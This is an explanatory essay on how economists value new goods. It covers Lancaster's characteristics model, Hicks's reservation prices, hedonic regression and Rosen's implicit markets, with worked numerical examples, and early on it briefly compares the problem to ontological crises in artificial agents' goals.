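# Characteristics models of consumer demand as a precedent for valuing unforeseen goods

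## Why does a new good leave a consumer's preferences undefined?

Characteristics models of consumer demand assume that people want goods for their properties, which economists call characteristics. A buyer of yoghurt cares about fat content and sweetness, and a commuter cares about travel time. The economist Kelvin Lancaster gave the approach its general form in 1966, and researchers now use its descendants to forecast sales of new products before their launch and to correct price indexes for changes in quality. Under this approach, tastes for characteristics should carry over to a good that did not exist when those tastes formed.

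The older theory, which most textbooks still teach first, defines preferences directly over a list of goods, so it leaves preferences for any good missing from the list undefined. Economists could accept this for a long time because they seldom studied the arrival of new goods. Romer (1994) observed in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions* that the typical economic model implicitly assumes that the set of goods never changes.

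Designers of artificial agents face a similar problem. Such an agent chooses actions using a model of its world, and its goal may be a score for each state of that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it is not obvious how the agent should score any state. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. Economists have worked on the consumer's version for much longer, and they can check some of their answers against what people later bought.

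### Preferences over a fixed list

Textbook consumer theory starts from a list of n goods. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, such as two loaves of bread, three litres of milk and no coffee. The consumer can rank any two bundles, and a utility function u(x₁, …, xₙ) represents the ranking by giving the preferred bundle the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters. Given prices and a budget, the theory predicts that consumers will buy the highest-ranked bundle they can afford. An economist who observes purchases at many different prices can infer much of u from them.

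Now good n+1 arrives. Bundles have n+1 entries and u accepts only n, so the economist needs a new function, v(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁). It seems reasonable to require that v agree with u whenever the consumer has none of the new good:

v(x₁, …, xₙ, 0) = u(x₁, …, xₙ)

Infinitely many functions pass that test. The function u + 5xₙ₊₁ describes someone who likes the new good, and u − 5xₙ₊₁ describes someone who dislikes it. If good 1 is bread, u + x₁xₙ₊₁ describes someone who wants the new good only together with bread. These three people bought the same things before the launch, so no amount of earlier purchase data could distinguish them. The test is itself an assumption, because a new good can change how people value the old ones, as electric light did with candles.

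The same problem arises in applied work. Suppose an economist describes a market of ten products with ten linear equations, each relating the sales of one product to all ten prices and to consumers' income. That takes 110 coefficients. An eleventh product raises the number to 132. Of the 22 extra coefficients, ten describe how sales of the old products respond to the new product's price, and twelve describe demand for the new product. Consumer theory relates some of these coefficients to one another, but none can be estimated from the old sales figures. Ackerberg, Benkard and colleagues (2006) point out in *Econometric Tools for Analyzing Market Outcomes* that such systems cannot be used to study demand for a good before its introduction, and they trace the problem to defining preferences over products.

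Lancaster had made the same diagnosis forty years earlier, in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966). He complained that the traditional theory discarded everything that makes one good different from another. It distinguishes a diamond from a loaf of bread only by their positions on the list of goods. He thought the theory was especially inadequate for new goods. It has to replace the old utility function with a completely new one, and even a full map of the consumer's preferences among the n old goods gives no information about the new map. He considered a theory close to empty if it could not use so much knowledge.

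A new good would not leave preferences undefined if the consumer had always had a utility function over all possible goods, including those not yet invented, with each missing good treated as having an infinite price. A consumer in 1900 would already have had a preference between radio and television but could not have afforded either. Lancaster considered this assumption but rejected it because it requires consumers to have incredible powers of imagination and yields no predictions.

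Romer's arithmetic shows how much imagination the device would require. A low-capacity floppy disk of the early 1990s held 360,000 × 8 binary digits, so by Romer's rounded count it could hold any of about 10 to the power of 1,000,000 different programs. Nearly all of them would be useless, but a utility function over all possible goods still has to rank them. Of the two objections, the one about prediction is more serious, because it would hold even if consumers had unlimited imaginations. At an infinite price nobody buys the good, however much they would like or dislike it. The three people with different functions v therefore still look identical, and the economist still doesn't know how each of them values the good, because that information is now in an unobservable part of an existing function instead of a missing one.

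### Hicks's reservation price

John Hicks had proposed a more useful version of the idea in 1940, while working on price indexes. An index that compares the cost of living in two years needs the price of each good in both. If a good was not on sale in the first year, its quantity for that year is zero and it has no price. Hicks proposed using the price that would have reduced the whole community's demand to zero. *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) quotes his proposal. Economists now call this the reservation price, the lowest price at which a consumer would buy none of the good. The method treats the arrival of a good as a price cut, from the reservation price to the price in the shop. According to Moll's *About John Hicks*, it has become the standard treatment of new goods in price indexes.

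A small example shows what the method needs. A shop starts selling a new drink at $8 a bottle and sells 20 bottles a week. It then tries $7 and sells 30, and tries $9 and sells 10. These three points lie on a straight line,

q = 100 − 10p

where p is the price and q the number of bottles. The line reaches zero sales at $10, so $10 is the reservation price. Customers who would have paid up to $10 paid $8, and their total gain is the triangle between the line and the shop price: ½ × 20 bottles × $2, or $20 a week.

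Every figure in that calculation comes from sales of the drink. In the week before the launch there were no sales and no price, which is equally consistent with a reservation price of $10, $100 or zero. Hicks's method fills this gap with the preferences that the economist observes after the launch. The National Research Council's *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002), a chapter of a review of American price indexes, states that this step assumes the consumer had the same preferences over old and new goods before the launch as after it. Sales data cannot test that assumption because the drink had no sales before the launch.

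The last stretch of the line is also guesswork, even after the launch, because nobody observed sales at prices between $9 and $10. Another common demand curve has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price always cuts sales by the same percentage. On the straight line, a 1 percent rise from $8 cuts sales by 4 percent. A constant-elasticity curve with that figure, drawn through the same point, stays fairly near the line over the prices the shop tried; at $9 it gives 12 or 13 bottles instead of 10. But it never reaches zero, so the reservation price is infinite. The customers' gain is still finite, at $160 of weekly spending divided by (4 − 1), or about $53. This is more than two and a half times the gain under the straight line, because of a part of the curve where there are no observations. Diewert and Feenstra show that when the two curves have the same slope at the point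 of purchase, the straight line always gives less than half the gain that the constant-elasticity curve does.

Economists have still applied the method to real products. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, estimated that the reservation price of a new breakfast cereal was about twice its actual price. The National Research Council's panel thought that such estimates relied too heavily on untestable assumptions about the shape of demand, and it advised against using them in the US Consumer Price Index. At that time, new goods often entered the index late, and their entry did not change its level. Video recorders, for example, entered in 1987, after their average price had fallen from more than $1,200 to less than $500.

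In newer work, economists ask people directly. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Diewert (2020) estimate reservation prices from experiments on how much compensation people want for giving up a product, and Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, apply choice experiments to goods such as Facebook and smartphone cameras. These methods don't require a sales record, but the product must still exist, since people can only give up what they have. An interviewer could describe a product that does not exist yet, but would have to use properties that the respondent already understands, and would therefore be relying on characteristics.

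In an old thought experiment, a person with $1,000 to spend chooses between the Sears, Roebuck catalogues of 1893 and 1993. According to official indexes, prices rose more than tenfold in between. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, expect most people to judge the true rise in the cost of living at three, five or seven times, because the later catalogue contains things that the earlier one lacks. A reader in 1993 could make that judgement, knowing of both steak at 50 cents a pound and the video recorder, but a shopper in 1893 could not, because the later goods were still unknown. Hicks's method takes the later reader's position, but a manufacturer or government that must decide about a good in advance is in the earlier shopper's position.

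### Three kinds of novelty

That shopper's difficulty depends on the good. Some new goods recombine familiar characteristics, some supply a familiar characteristic at a level nobody has experienced, and a few may have an entirely new characteristic.

The motor car is an example of a new mix of characteristics. Bresnahan and Gordon describe transport by five characteristics: cost, speed, comfort, by-products, and flexibility about when and where to travel. Horses were flexible, but slow, dirty and expensive. Railways were fast and, on long trips, comfortable, but they ran only between fixed points at fixed times. The car combined the speed of the railway with the flexibility of the horse. A traveller in 1890 had never seen that combination, but had made many choices that involved speed and flexibility separately.

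A new good can be hard to value even when each of its characteristics is within the range of existing goods. Suppose a horse scores 2 for speed and 9 for flexibility, and a train scores 9 and 2. Any weighted average of the two has scores that add up to 11. A car with 7 and 8 adds up to 15, so no blend of horse and train can match it. Ackerberg and colleagues expect estimated preferences to be of little help for products outside the blends of existing ones, and they note that many of the most successful launches, such as the laptop computer, were products of this kind. How much this matters depends on how the characteristics work together. If speed and flexibility each add a fixed amount to utility, choices between horse and train may reveal both amounts, which can be added to value the car. But if speed is worth more to somebody who can also leave at any hour, choices between horse and train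 won't show the extra value.

Computers mostly illustrate the case of an unseen level of a familiar characteristic. Early machines were large, slow and unreliable and had little storage, and later ones improved in all these respects far beyond what any early user had experienced. Users knew what speed was, but nobody could tell from past purchases whether the thousandth increase in speed would be worth as much as the first or almost nothing. The drink seller faced the same difficulty of a curve that extends past the last observation, but here the curve is for a characteristic.

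It is debatable whether anyone ever meets a wholly unknown characteristic. Bresnahan and Gordon tend to describe new goods as better ways to satisfy lasting wants, such as travel, entertainment and light after dark. A list of such wants has little room for a new entry. But the National Research Council names mobile phones, home computers and video recorders as products whose characteristics would be hard to repackage into existing goods and services, however broadly one drew the categories. Both views of the video recorder are defensible. It adds nothing new to a list that includes "entertainment", though nobody in 1970 could have said how much entertainment one machine would supply. A narrower list, with screen size and number of channels, is easy to measure but omits recording a programme to watch the next day. A list broad enough never to need a new entry is usually too vague to measure,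 so the third case, a wholly unknown characteristic, remains.

Romer turned this into an objection to Lancaster. If every apparently new good is a bundle of characteristics from a fixed list, then the theory allows nothing truly new, and the assumption of a closed list has only moved from goods to characteristics. Romer is right that the assumption remains, but it does less harm there if new characteristics appear much less often than new goods. By Hausman's count, breakfast cereal makers launched about 190 brands in the United States between 1980 and 1992, and those brands probably did not introduce 190 new characteristics.

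## How do preferences over characteristics extend to a new good?

In the model from Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, each cereal is a set of characteristics in fixed proportions, and a shopper has preferences over the characteristics, not the cereals themselves.

### Lancaster's model

A consumer buys a list of quantities, x, one for each good. The consumption technology is a table, B, with a row for each characteristic and a column for each good. Each entry is the amount of a characteristic in one unit of a good. Multiplying the table by the purchases gives the total amounts of the characteristics, z:

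z = Bx

If a yoghurt contains 5 grams of fat and a croissant contains 12, then two yoghurts and a croissant contain 2 × 5 + 12 = 22 grams, which is the fat row of the equation. A utility function U(z) ranks the totals. Shops sell yoghurt rather than fat, so the budget limits the cost of x at market prices to the consumer's income. The consumer buys the affordable x with the highest U(z).

Preferences over goods follow from these parts. Polisson (2011), in *Goods versus Characteristics*, calls the result a derived utility function:

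u(x) = U(Bx)

When a new good arrives, B gains a column, but U doesn't change because it is defined over characteristics, not goods. If the consumer buys none of the new good, the old ranking still holds. Infinitely many utility functions over the enlarged set of goods have that property. The characteristics model selects one of them using only the new column, which a manufacturer can fill in by measuring a prototype. Lancaster (1966) presented the same view of consumers in *Change and Innovation in the Technology of Consumption*, published in the *American Economic Review*. The title fits the model's treatment of a new good as a change in technology, not in tastes.

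The model can do this only because it is more restrictive than the theory it replaces. Polisson points out that it is a special case of the goods model, because purchases that fit stable preferences over characteristics always fit stable preferences over goods, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the older theory allows someone to strongly prefer one of two goods with identical characteristics, while Lancaster's model rules this out unless the goods differ in some characteristic that the economist left out.

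### A worked example

Suppose a consumer has $10 and cares about two characteristics, whose amounts are z₁ and z₂. Goods A and B cost $1 each. One unit of A supplies 4 units of the first characteristic and 1 of the second, written (4, 1), and one unit of B supplies (1, 4). Utility is z₁ × z₂, so the consumer likes both characteristics and prefers a balance to an excess of either. The best purchase is five units of each good, which together supply (25, 25).

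A firm then develops good C, which supplies (3, 3). With a, b and c for the quantities, utility over goods changes from (4a + b)(a + 4b) to (4a + b + 3c)(a + 4b + 3c). If C also sells for $1, the consumer has these options, among others:

| Purchase for $10 | First characteristic | Second characteristic | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of A | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| 5 of A and 5 of B | 25 | 25 | 625 |
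| 10 of B | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 10 of C | 30 | 30 | 900 |

No mixture of C with an old good does better than C alone, so C replaces both A and B.

The firm can also work out C's reservation price in advance. Lancaster (1975), in *The Theory of Household Behavior*, derived implicit prices for characteristics from the prices of goods. Call them q₁ and q₂. For somebody who buys both A and B, the characteristics in each good must be worth exactly what the good costs:

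4q₁ + q₂ = $1
q₁ + 4q₂ = $1

Both implicit prices are therefore 20 cents, and the characteristics in one unit of C are worth 3 × $0.20 + 3 × $0.20 = $1.20. Ladd (1978), in *Research on Product Characteristics*, states the general rule that a consumer does not buy a product whose price exceeds the summed value of its characteristics. A mixture of 0.6 units of A and 0.6 units of B also supplies (3, 3) and costs $1.20. Above that price, nobody has a reason to buy C, whatever their utility function, because the mixture supplies the same characteristics for less.

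We can also calculate the consumer's gain from the launch. With C at $1, the consumer gets (30, 30), which would cost $12 using only A and B. If C disappeared, the consumer would need another $2 to be as well off, which is the compensating variation. Hicks's method needs sales data for the new good to estimate both figures. Here we can calculate them from the prices of the old goods, the quantities of them people bought, and C's column in the table.

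Lancaster showed that the characteristics model has the same implications for demand as the traditional one when there are as many goods as characteristics and no column of the table is a linear combination of the others. This was the case before C arrived, when there were two goods and two characteristics. The characteristics model makes new predictions when goods outnumber characteristics, as they do once C is added.

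The reservation price is harder to find for a consumer who bought only one of the old goods. Suppose someone spends all $10 on A. Then 4q₁ + q₂ = $1 as before, but the characteristics in a unit of B may be worth less than a dollar. If this person cares nothing for the second characteristic, q₁ is 25 cents and C is worth 75 cents. If the person is on the verge of buying some B, C is worth $1.20. The person's purchases are consistent with any value of C between these two.

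LibreTexts' *Lancaster’s (1966) Characteristics Model* has a similar example with apples. Red Delicious is sweeter, Golden Delicious is crisper, and both cost $6 a unit. A new apple, the Fuji, is as sweet as Red Delicious and as crisp as Golden Delicious. At $10 nobody buys the Fuji. At $8 it just becomes competitive, and at $7 people who like a balance of sweetness and crispness switch to it. People who care only about sweetness stay with Red Delicious, which is just as sweet and costs $6. A firm that wants to forecast total sales therefore has to know how tastes vary across buyers.

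Extending preferences to a new good also requires knowing U at levels of the characteristics that nobody has reached. If C cost 10 cents, the $10 would buy (300, 300). The formula z₁ × z₂ assigns a utility to that point, but purchases before the launch can't show whether it is right, because a consumer who had enough of each characteristic at 40 units would also have bought five units of A and five of B.

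### A characteristic no earlier good had

Now suppose that C also supplies one unit of a third characteristic, which A and B lack. Since only the order of utilities matters, the old preferences can take the more convenient form √(z₁z₂), and the simplest extension adds a term for the newcomer:

√(z₁z₂) + k × z₃

Before the launch z₃ was always zero, so everyone bought five units of each old good, whatever their value of k. A person's reservation price for C is $1.20 plus 40 cents times k. Someone with k = 1 would pay up to $1.60, and someone with k = −1, who dislikes the third characteristic, only up to 80 cents. With k = −3 the reservation price is zero. We can therefore no longer infer a person's reservation price for C from past purchases, just as we couldn't under the older theory.

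The gap is smaller than it was, though. The economist still knows that the two familiar characteristics contribute $1.20, at least if the new one doesn't change their value, and needs only one more number rather than an entire new utility function. If people will clearly like the third characteristic, $1.20 is a lower limit on C's value. And if this consumer already regularly bought a little of some good D, which supplied only that characteristic at 30 cents a unit, C would be worth $1.50.

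An incomplete list of characteristics can also make the forecast wrong when the new good has *less* of an unlisted characteristic than the old ones. Suppose every unit of A and B contains one unit of a property the economist never recorded, perhaps a familiar taste, and C contains none. With both old goods at $1, any way of spending the $10 supplies ten units of the property. It therefore has no effect on the choice between A and B, and the economist could not have detected the omission from earlier purchases at those prices. Yet if people value the property at k = 0.5 in the formula above, they will pay only $1.00 for C, not the $1.20 the economist forecast. Such omissions are common in practice, and economists have developed ways to estimate what their lists leave out.

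### The same table for everyone

Lancaster assumed that the consumption technology is objective. Eastwood, Brooker and Terry (1986), in *Household Nutrient Demand*, explain that people in the model differ in how they value characteristics, but not in how much of each they think a product supplies. Laboratory measurements can therefore help answer a question about preferences. The assumption is close to true for fat in yoghurt, because a chemist's measurement doesn't depend on who will eat the yoghurt.

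The assumption that a good supplies the same characteristics to everyone is less convincing for goods that people have to operate. A fast car supplies no speed to someone who cannot drive it, and a sewing machine supplies more to a tailor than to a beginner. Eastwood and colleagues describe the technology as depending on a product's measurable properties and on the consumer's knowledge of what it can do. Consumers are likely to know little about what a new good can do. If the consumer in the example believes that C supplies (2, 2), the reservation price falls to 80 cents, and the consumer does not buy C at $1 even though its true characteristics are worth $1.20.

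An economist who sees this refusal cannot tell whether it comes from the mistaken belief or from a dislike of C. LibreTexts mentions reliability ratings of cars by outside organisations, test drives, and trained panels that score the texture and aftertaste of foods. These bring beliefs closer to the measured table. Some marketing researchers have instead used consumers' own perceptions of products as the characteristics. That may describe choices better, but a firm then has to ask people how they perceive a product before it can fill in the product's column.

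### Adding up

The equation z = Bx also assumes that the characteristics of a purchase are the sum of the characteristics of the goods in it. W. M. Gorman had used the same assumption a decade before Lancaster, in a paper on quality differences in the egg market. The Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station issued it as a working paper in 1956, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it only in 1980. Suppose that eggs differ only in size and freshness. The prices of twelve grades then all follow from two implicit prices, one for size and one for freshness, and a dealer could use these to price a thirteenth grade from its size and freshness.

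Gorman and Myles (2018), in a dictionary entry on characteristics, trace the linear model further back to Rowntree's studies of working-class budgets in York before and after the First World War, wartime budgets for human needs, and the work of nutritionists. All of these treated food as a bundle of nutrients, and it is natural to add up the amounts of a nutrient in different foods.

Gorman and Myles also give an argument that adding up is more than a convenience. Start with the looser assumption that the total of each characteristic is some function of the goods bought, zⱼ = fⱼ(x), and that the price of each good is some function of the implicit prices, pᵢ = gᵢ(q). Then require that the money spent on goods always equals the value of the characteristics they supply:

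Σ gᵢ(q) xᵢ = Σ qⱼ fⱼ(x)

Differentiating each side with respect to the quantity of good i and then the implicit price of characteristic j gives the slope of gᵢ on the left, which depends only on implicit prices, and the slope of fⱼ on the right, which depends only on quantities. Because prices and quantities can vary independently, the two slopes can always be equal only if both are constant. Each unit of good i must therefore supply a fixed amount of characteristic j, as in the linear model.

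The difficulty with this argument is that it requires spending and value always to match. Many characteristics do not behave that way. For example, two cars that can each reach 60 kilometres an hour do not let their owner travel at 120. Lancaster (1990), in *The Economics of Product Variety*, recalls that the 1966 article separated combinable goods from noncombinable ones and treated the difference as a property of the technology. According to *Hedonic price function estimation in economics and marketing* (2010), Lancaster argued strongly against taking combinability for granted.

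The worked example shows how much depends on it. Suppose the consumer must choose a single good and spend the whole $10 on it. The best available outcome before the launch is then (40, 10) or (10, 40), and the balanced C becomes more attractive. How much more depends on the form of U:

| Utility | Reservation price of C if goods combine | Reservation price of C if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ | $1.20 | $1.20 |
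| z₁ × z₂ | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| the smaller of z₁ and z₂ | $1.20 | $3.00 |

If goods combine, an economist can tell these three people apart by how they respond when A becomes slightly cheaper than B. The first buys only A, the second shifts gradually towards A, and the third keeps buying equal amounts. If goods do not combine, all three buy whichever of A and B is cheaper, whatever the prices and their incomes, so no record of their purchases could distinguish a reservation price of $1.20 from one of $3.00. The same is true of the traveller in 1890, who had to choose between horse and train.

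Adding up can also fail because goods in combination may have characteristics that neither has alone, as Lancaster pointed out in the 1966 article. One example there is a dinner party, which combines a meal with a social setting and offers something the guests would not get by eating alone and meeting afterwards. Lancaster's full model can accommodate this because it attaches characteristics to consumption activities, each of which may use several goods, so the dinner party gets its own column. The form z = Bx is the simple case in which every activity uses one good.

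That repair becomes unwieldy if interactions are common. Ten goods form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, each of which might need a column. The older theory had a similar problem with its growing number of coefficients. But an investigator can measure what a pair of goods does together before the launch, whereas nobody can measure demand for a good that is not on sale.

Interactions also affect which goods compete. In the simplest characteristics models, products that share characteristics are substitutes. *Endogenous Product Design* (Rodrigues 2026) offers a more flexible version, in which the characteristics that make goods useful also at least partly shape competition between them, and some characteristics matter more for competition than others. A firm using such a model would need to know how much people like a new product's characteristics and how those characteristics affect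 demand for rival products.

### Stable tastes

The remaining assumption is that U does not change when C arrives. Hicks's method needs the same assumption and cannot test it. Lancaster's model allows a partial test. People bought the characteristics before C arrived, so an economist can check whether one U fits their purchases both before and after.

A poor fit would not show that tastes had changed, however. Suppose C sells at $1.10 and a consumer whose predicted reservation price is $1.20 does not buy it. The launch advertising may have changed what the consumer wants, but the consumer may also have underestimated C's characteristics, C may go badly with other things in the kitchen, or it may have an unpleasant smell that nobody put on the list. An economist who is free to choose among these explanations afterwards can reconcile almost any purchase with the model, so a forecast is useful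 only if someone fixed the list and the table beforehand.

### How many goods does one person buy?

The model does make one prediction that needs no estimate of U. If goods outnumber characteristics, a consumer never needs to buy more kinds of goods than there are characteristics. In the example, a person would buy A, B and C together only if each were worth exactly its price. The prices of A and B already fix both implicit prices at 20 cents, so C would have to cost $1.20. At any other price, the person could get the same characteristics for less money by dropping at least one of the three.

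Polisson states the exception as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which means that a single set of implicit prices must account for the price of every good the person buys. If the basket contains more goods than characteristics, prices satisfy this condition only by coincidence.

Shopping baskets often contain more goods than the model predicts if the list of characteristics is short. Someone who cares only about fat and sweetness, for example, should never need more than two kinds of yoghurt. Lancaster's household paper offers one explanation, which is that most purchase records describe households rather than individuals. In its illustration, two household members choose among six goods with two characteristics. Each buys two goods, as the model predicts, but their tastes differ and they choose different pairs, so the household buys four. An analyst who treated the household as one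 person would conclude that it was shopping inefficiently, since one person could have obtained the same totals of the two characteristics with two goods.

Larger households should show more of this apparent inefficiency, so the explanation can be tested. But it doesn't account for a person who lives alone and buys five different yoghurts. A defender of the model can add characteristics to cover that case, perhaps including variety itself, but each addition raises the number of different goods the model allows a person to buy and so weakens its prediction. Researchers have since applied revealed preference tests to purchase records to check whether any stable preferences of the kind the model requires could have produced them.

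### Early criticism and replies

Economists soon disputed the assumptions. Hendler published *Lancaster's New Approach to Consumer Demand and Its Limitations* in the *American Economic Review* in 1975. Around the same time, George Ladd and colleagues at Iowa State University were developing a similar model that, according to Eastwood and colleagues, avoided "the controversial assumptions".

Ladd's version relaxes adding up. It replaces the fixed amount of each characteristic per unit with the marginal yield, the extra amount that one more unit supplies given everything else the consumer has. Under the modified pricing rule, the price of a good that someone buys equals the sum of its marginal yields, each multiplied by the implicit price of the characteristic. The rule can therefore account for a second car that adds little to a household's speed. But the value of a new good now depends on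 the rest of the basket, so a single measurement of a prototype is no longer enough to determine it.

Eastwood and colleagues, whose model is a variant of Ladd's, also let a characteristic have negative value, provided that the good's other characteristics make up for it. This change is sensible because many people regard sugar or weight as a drawback, and the arithmetic of implicit prices works equally well with negative values. But it widens the range of possible values for C, because the consumer who bought only A might dislike the second characteristic, in which case C could be worth less than 75 cents.

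The argument continued in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, where Ladd and Martin Zober published a model of consumer reactions to product characteristics in 1977. Brian Ratchford criticised the model in June 1979 in an article on putting such models into practice. Ladd and Zober replied within months in *Detailed Reply And Comment On Ratchford's Paper On Product Characteristics* (1979).

Ladd had by then surveyed the evidence and found no study inconsistent with the model's main hypotheses. The survey included findings that beer consumption was related to the beer's strength and that better colour in peaches affected their sales. These results support the claim that characteristics influence demand, but only weakly support the much stronger claim that a short list of characteristics determines it, which a forecast for an unsold good requires.

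Ladd's Iowa model also allows each product to have a characteristic that no other product shares, and this change matters more for new goods. It answers the complaint that goods are more than the sum of a few common properties, and it would explain why someone prefers one of two yoghurts with the same fat and sugar. But a new yoghurt would then have a unique characteristic too, and earlier purchases could not reveal that characteristic's value, just as with the third characteristic of good C. Eastwood and colleagues removed the term for unique characteristics in their study of food, assuming that the foods people bought shared all the relevant characteristics. Their version can be used to value a food that is not yet on sale only if that assumption also holds for the new food.

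## What do hedonic prices reveal about preferences?

In the worked example of Lancaster's model, two goods and two equations were enough to calculate the implicit price of each characteristic. Real markets offer hundreds of products, and no such equations fit all their prices exactly, so economists estimate implicit prices by regression. A hedonic regression finds the formula that best predicts a product's price from its characteristics. The hedonic price of a characteristic is how much the predicted price rises with one more unit of it.

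The method is older than Lancaster's theory. In 1928 Frederick Waugh related the price of asparagus in Boston to the length of green on the stalks. Andrew Court applied the idea to cars in 1939 under the name "hedonic", and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, explains that Court and Griliches wanted to correct price indexes. Newer models often had more desirable characteristics, so inflation did not explain all of the price difference between new and old models.

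### Pricing a laptop that is not yet on sale

Suppose a shop sells four laptops that differ in memory and battery life:

| Laptop | Memory (gigabytes) | Battery (hours) | Shop price | Price from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | $550 | $540 |
| B | 16 | 6 | $690 | $700 |
| C | 8 | 10 | $650 | $660 |
| D | 16 | 10 | $830 | $820 |

The straight-line formula with the smallest sum of squared errors is

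price = 200 + 20 × memory + 30 × battery

A firm planning a laptop with 12 gigabytes and nine hours can therefore impute a price of 200 + 240 + 270 = $710. It needs only the characteristics and prices of the four laptops, not any information about buyers.

The formula's price is $10 too low for the laptop that is weak in both characteristics and the one that is strong in both, and $10 too high for the other two. A formula in which memory adds more to the price of a laptop with a longer battery life would fit all four exactly. Both formulas give $710 for the planned laptop, but for one with 32 gigabytes of memory and 20 hours of battery life, far outside the range of the data, the first gives $1,440 and the second $1,740. Many researchers predict the logarithm of the price instead, because, as *GenZ* (2025) notes, some characteristics multiply a price rather than add to it.

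Triplett (1976), in *Consumer Demand and Characteristics of Consumption Goods*, explained what such a formula measures by imagining that grocers fill carts with assortments of food and put a single price on each cart. A hedonic regression on the carts estimates what bread and milk would have cost on the shelf. Shelf prices determine what a shopper can afford, but not what the shopper wants. Triplett concluded that the hedonic formula corresponds to the shopper's budget constraint and cannot be derived from preferences.

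### Rosen's market for characteristics

Prices contain some information about preferences, because each buyer picked one cart over the others. Rosen (1974) worked out how much information they contain in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*.

Rosen's buyer has income y, buys one unit of a product with characteristics z, and spends the rest on other things. The bid function θ is the most that this buyer could pay for z and still reach a given level of utility u:

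U(y − θ, z) = u

Each level of utility has its own bid curve, and lower bids go with higher utility, since they leave more money for other things. The buyer does best on the lowest bid curve that still touches the market's price curve, p(z). At the point of contact, z*, the two curves have the same height and the same slope:

θ(z*) = p(z*) and ∂θ/∂zᵢ = ∂p/∂zᵢ for each characteristic i

The most a buyer would pay for another hour of battery life must match what that hour adds to the laptop's price, because a buyer who valued it at more than that would have bought a longer-lasting laptop.

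A firm's offer function gives the lowest price per unit at which the firm would supply z and earn a given profit. The firm does best on the highest offer curve that touches the price curve. The offer curves of firms that are good at making long-lasting batteries touch the price curve at a high number of hours, as do the bid curves of the buyers who care most about battery life. The price curve therefore lies above the buyers' bid curves and below the firms' offer curves.

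Unlike Lancaster, Rosen assumed that buyers cannot combine products. In his example, someone who wants a 9-foot car cannot get the same result by driving a 6-foot car for six months and a 12-foot car for the next six. If buyers could mix products this way, they would avoid any product that cost more than an equivalent mixture, and the price curve would tend towards a straight line. Because they can't, the curve may bend, so the hedonic price of an extra hour of battery life may depend on how many hours a laptop already has. The theory also requires perfect competition and a range of products so wide that choice is practically continuous.

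### One purchase gives one slope

Suppose that laptops differ only in battery life, z, and that the price curve is p(z) = 200 + 2z² dollars, so its slope is 4z. Ann buys a ten-hour laptop for $400. The slope there is $40, so Ann values one more hour at about $40. A manufacturer wants to know how much she would pay for twenty hours. Here are three possible answers:

| Ann's value for another hour when she has z hours | Value to her of going from 10 to 20 hours | Most she would pay for a 20-hour laptop |
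|---|---|---|
| always $40 | $400 | $800 |
| $400 ÷ z | $277 | $677 |
| $80 − $4 × z | $200 | $600 |

Ann would buy the ten-hour laptop whichever of these tastes she had. If the manufacturer offered a 20-hour laptop at $700, she would switch only if she had the tastes in the top row. If 20-hour laptops were already on sale at $1,000, the price on the curve, her choice would show that she values one at no more than $1,000, but not which row describes her.

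Adding other buyers doesn't solve the problem. Ben buys a five-hour laptop, where the slope of the price curve is $20. A line through Ben's and Ann's points only traces that slope, 4z. It doesn't show that people will pay more for another hour the more hours they have, because Ben and Ann have different bid curves. Rosen wrote that observed marginal prices "reveal little about underlying supply and demand functions".

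If all buyers were identical and only sellers differed, every purchase would lie on the buyers' common bid curve, so the price curve would reveal that curve. If all sellers were identical, the price curve would instead reveal their common offer curve. When both sides vary, Rosen proposed a two-step method. The economist first runs the hedonic regression and calculates the slope of the price curve at each buyer's purchase. The economist then uses those slopes as prices in ordinary supply and demand equations, where buyers' income, age and education shift demand, and firms' costs and technology shift supply.

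This method is weak because the slopes are not new observations. In the laptop market, the economist calculates each slope as 4z, so regressing the slopes on hours just returns the 4. Any other answer must come from differences between buyers or firms, or from an assumption about the form of the equations. A second market would help more. In a city where the price curve is 200 + 4z², Ann would buy 5 hours with the tastes in the top row, about 7.1 with those in the middle row and about 6.7 with those in the bottom row. But Ann lives in only one city, so the economist has to assume that somebody in the other city has the same tastes.

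Early applications gave mixed results. Witte, Erekson and Sumka (1979), in *An Estimate of a Structural Hedonic Price Model of the Housing Market*, estimated bid and offer functions for home quality, home size and lot size. The coefficient on each characteristic was negative, as theory predicts. Zajicek (1990), in *Valuation of Quality Determinants in Consumer Demand for Automobiles*, found the opposite for many characteristics of cars. People's willingness to pay for more of a characteristic seemed to rise with the amount they bought, as it does on the misleading line through Ben and Ann. Zajicek attributed this mainly to government quality standards and to the way the hedonic method handles curved relationships.

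Economists can learn more from a purchase by assuming a formula for utility. *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2023) describes a common choice, in which a buyer's value for a characteristic is proportional to the logarithm of its amount. The constant of proportionality is then the slope times the amount bought. For Ann it is $40 × 10 = $400, which gives the middle row of the table. Under this formula, a single purchase determines her value for any number of hours, but the $277 depends as much on the assumed logarithm as on her purchase.

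The estimated slope of the hedonic price function may be wrong if the list of characteristics is incomplete. Bajari and colleagues show that the slope equals buyers' average willingness to pay for a little more of a characteristic if, among other conditions, the missing characteristics are unrelated to the listed ones. If laptops with longer battery life also tend to have better screens, and the data omit screen quality, the estimated price of battery life will include part of the price of a better screen.

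### Costs and markups

Rosen's sellers are too small to influence prices. Pakes instead started from firms that set their own prices, which fits most markets with a steady flow of new products, since firms need a margin above production cost to recover what they spent on development. For a firm with one product,

price = marginal cost + D ÷ |∂D/∂p|

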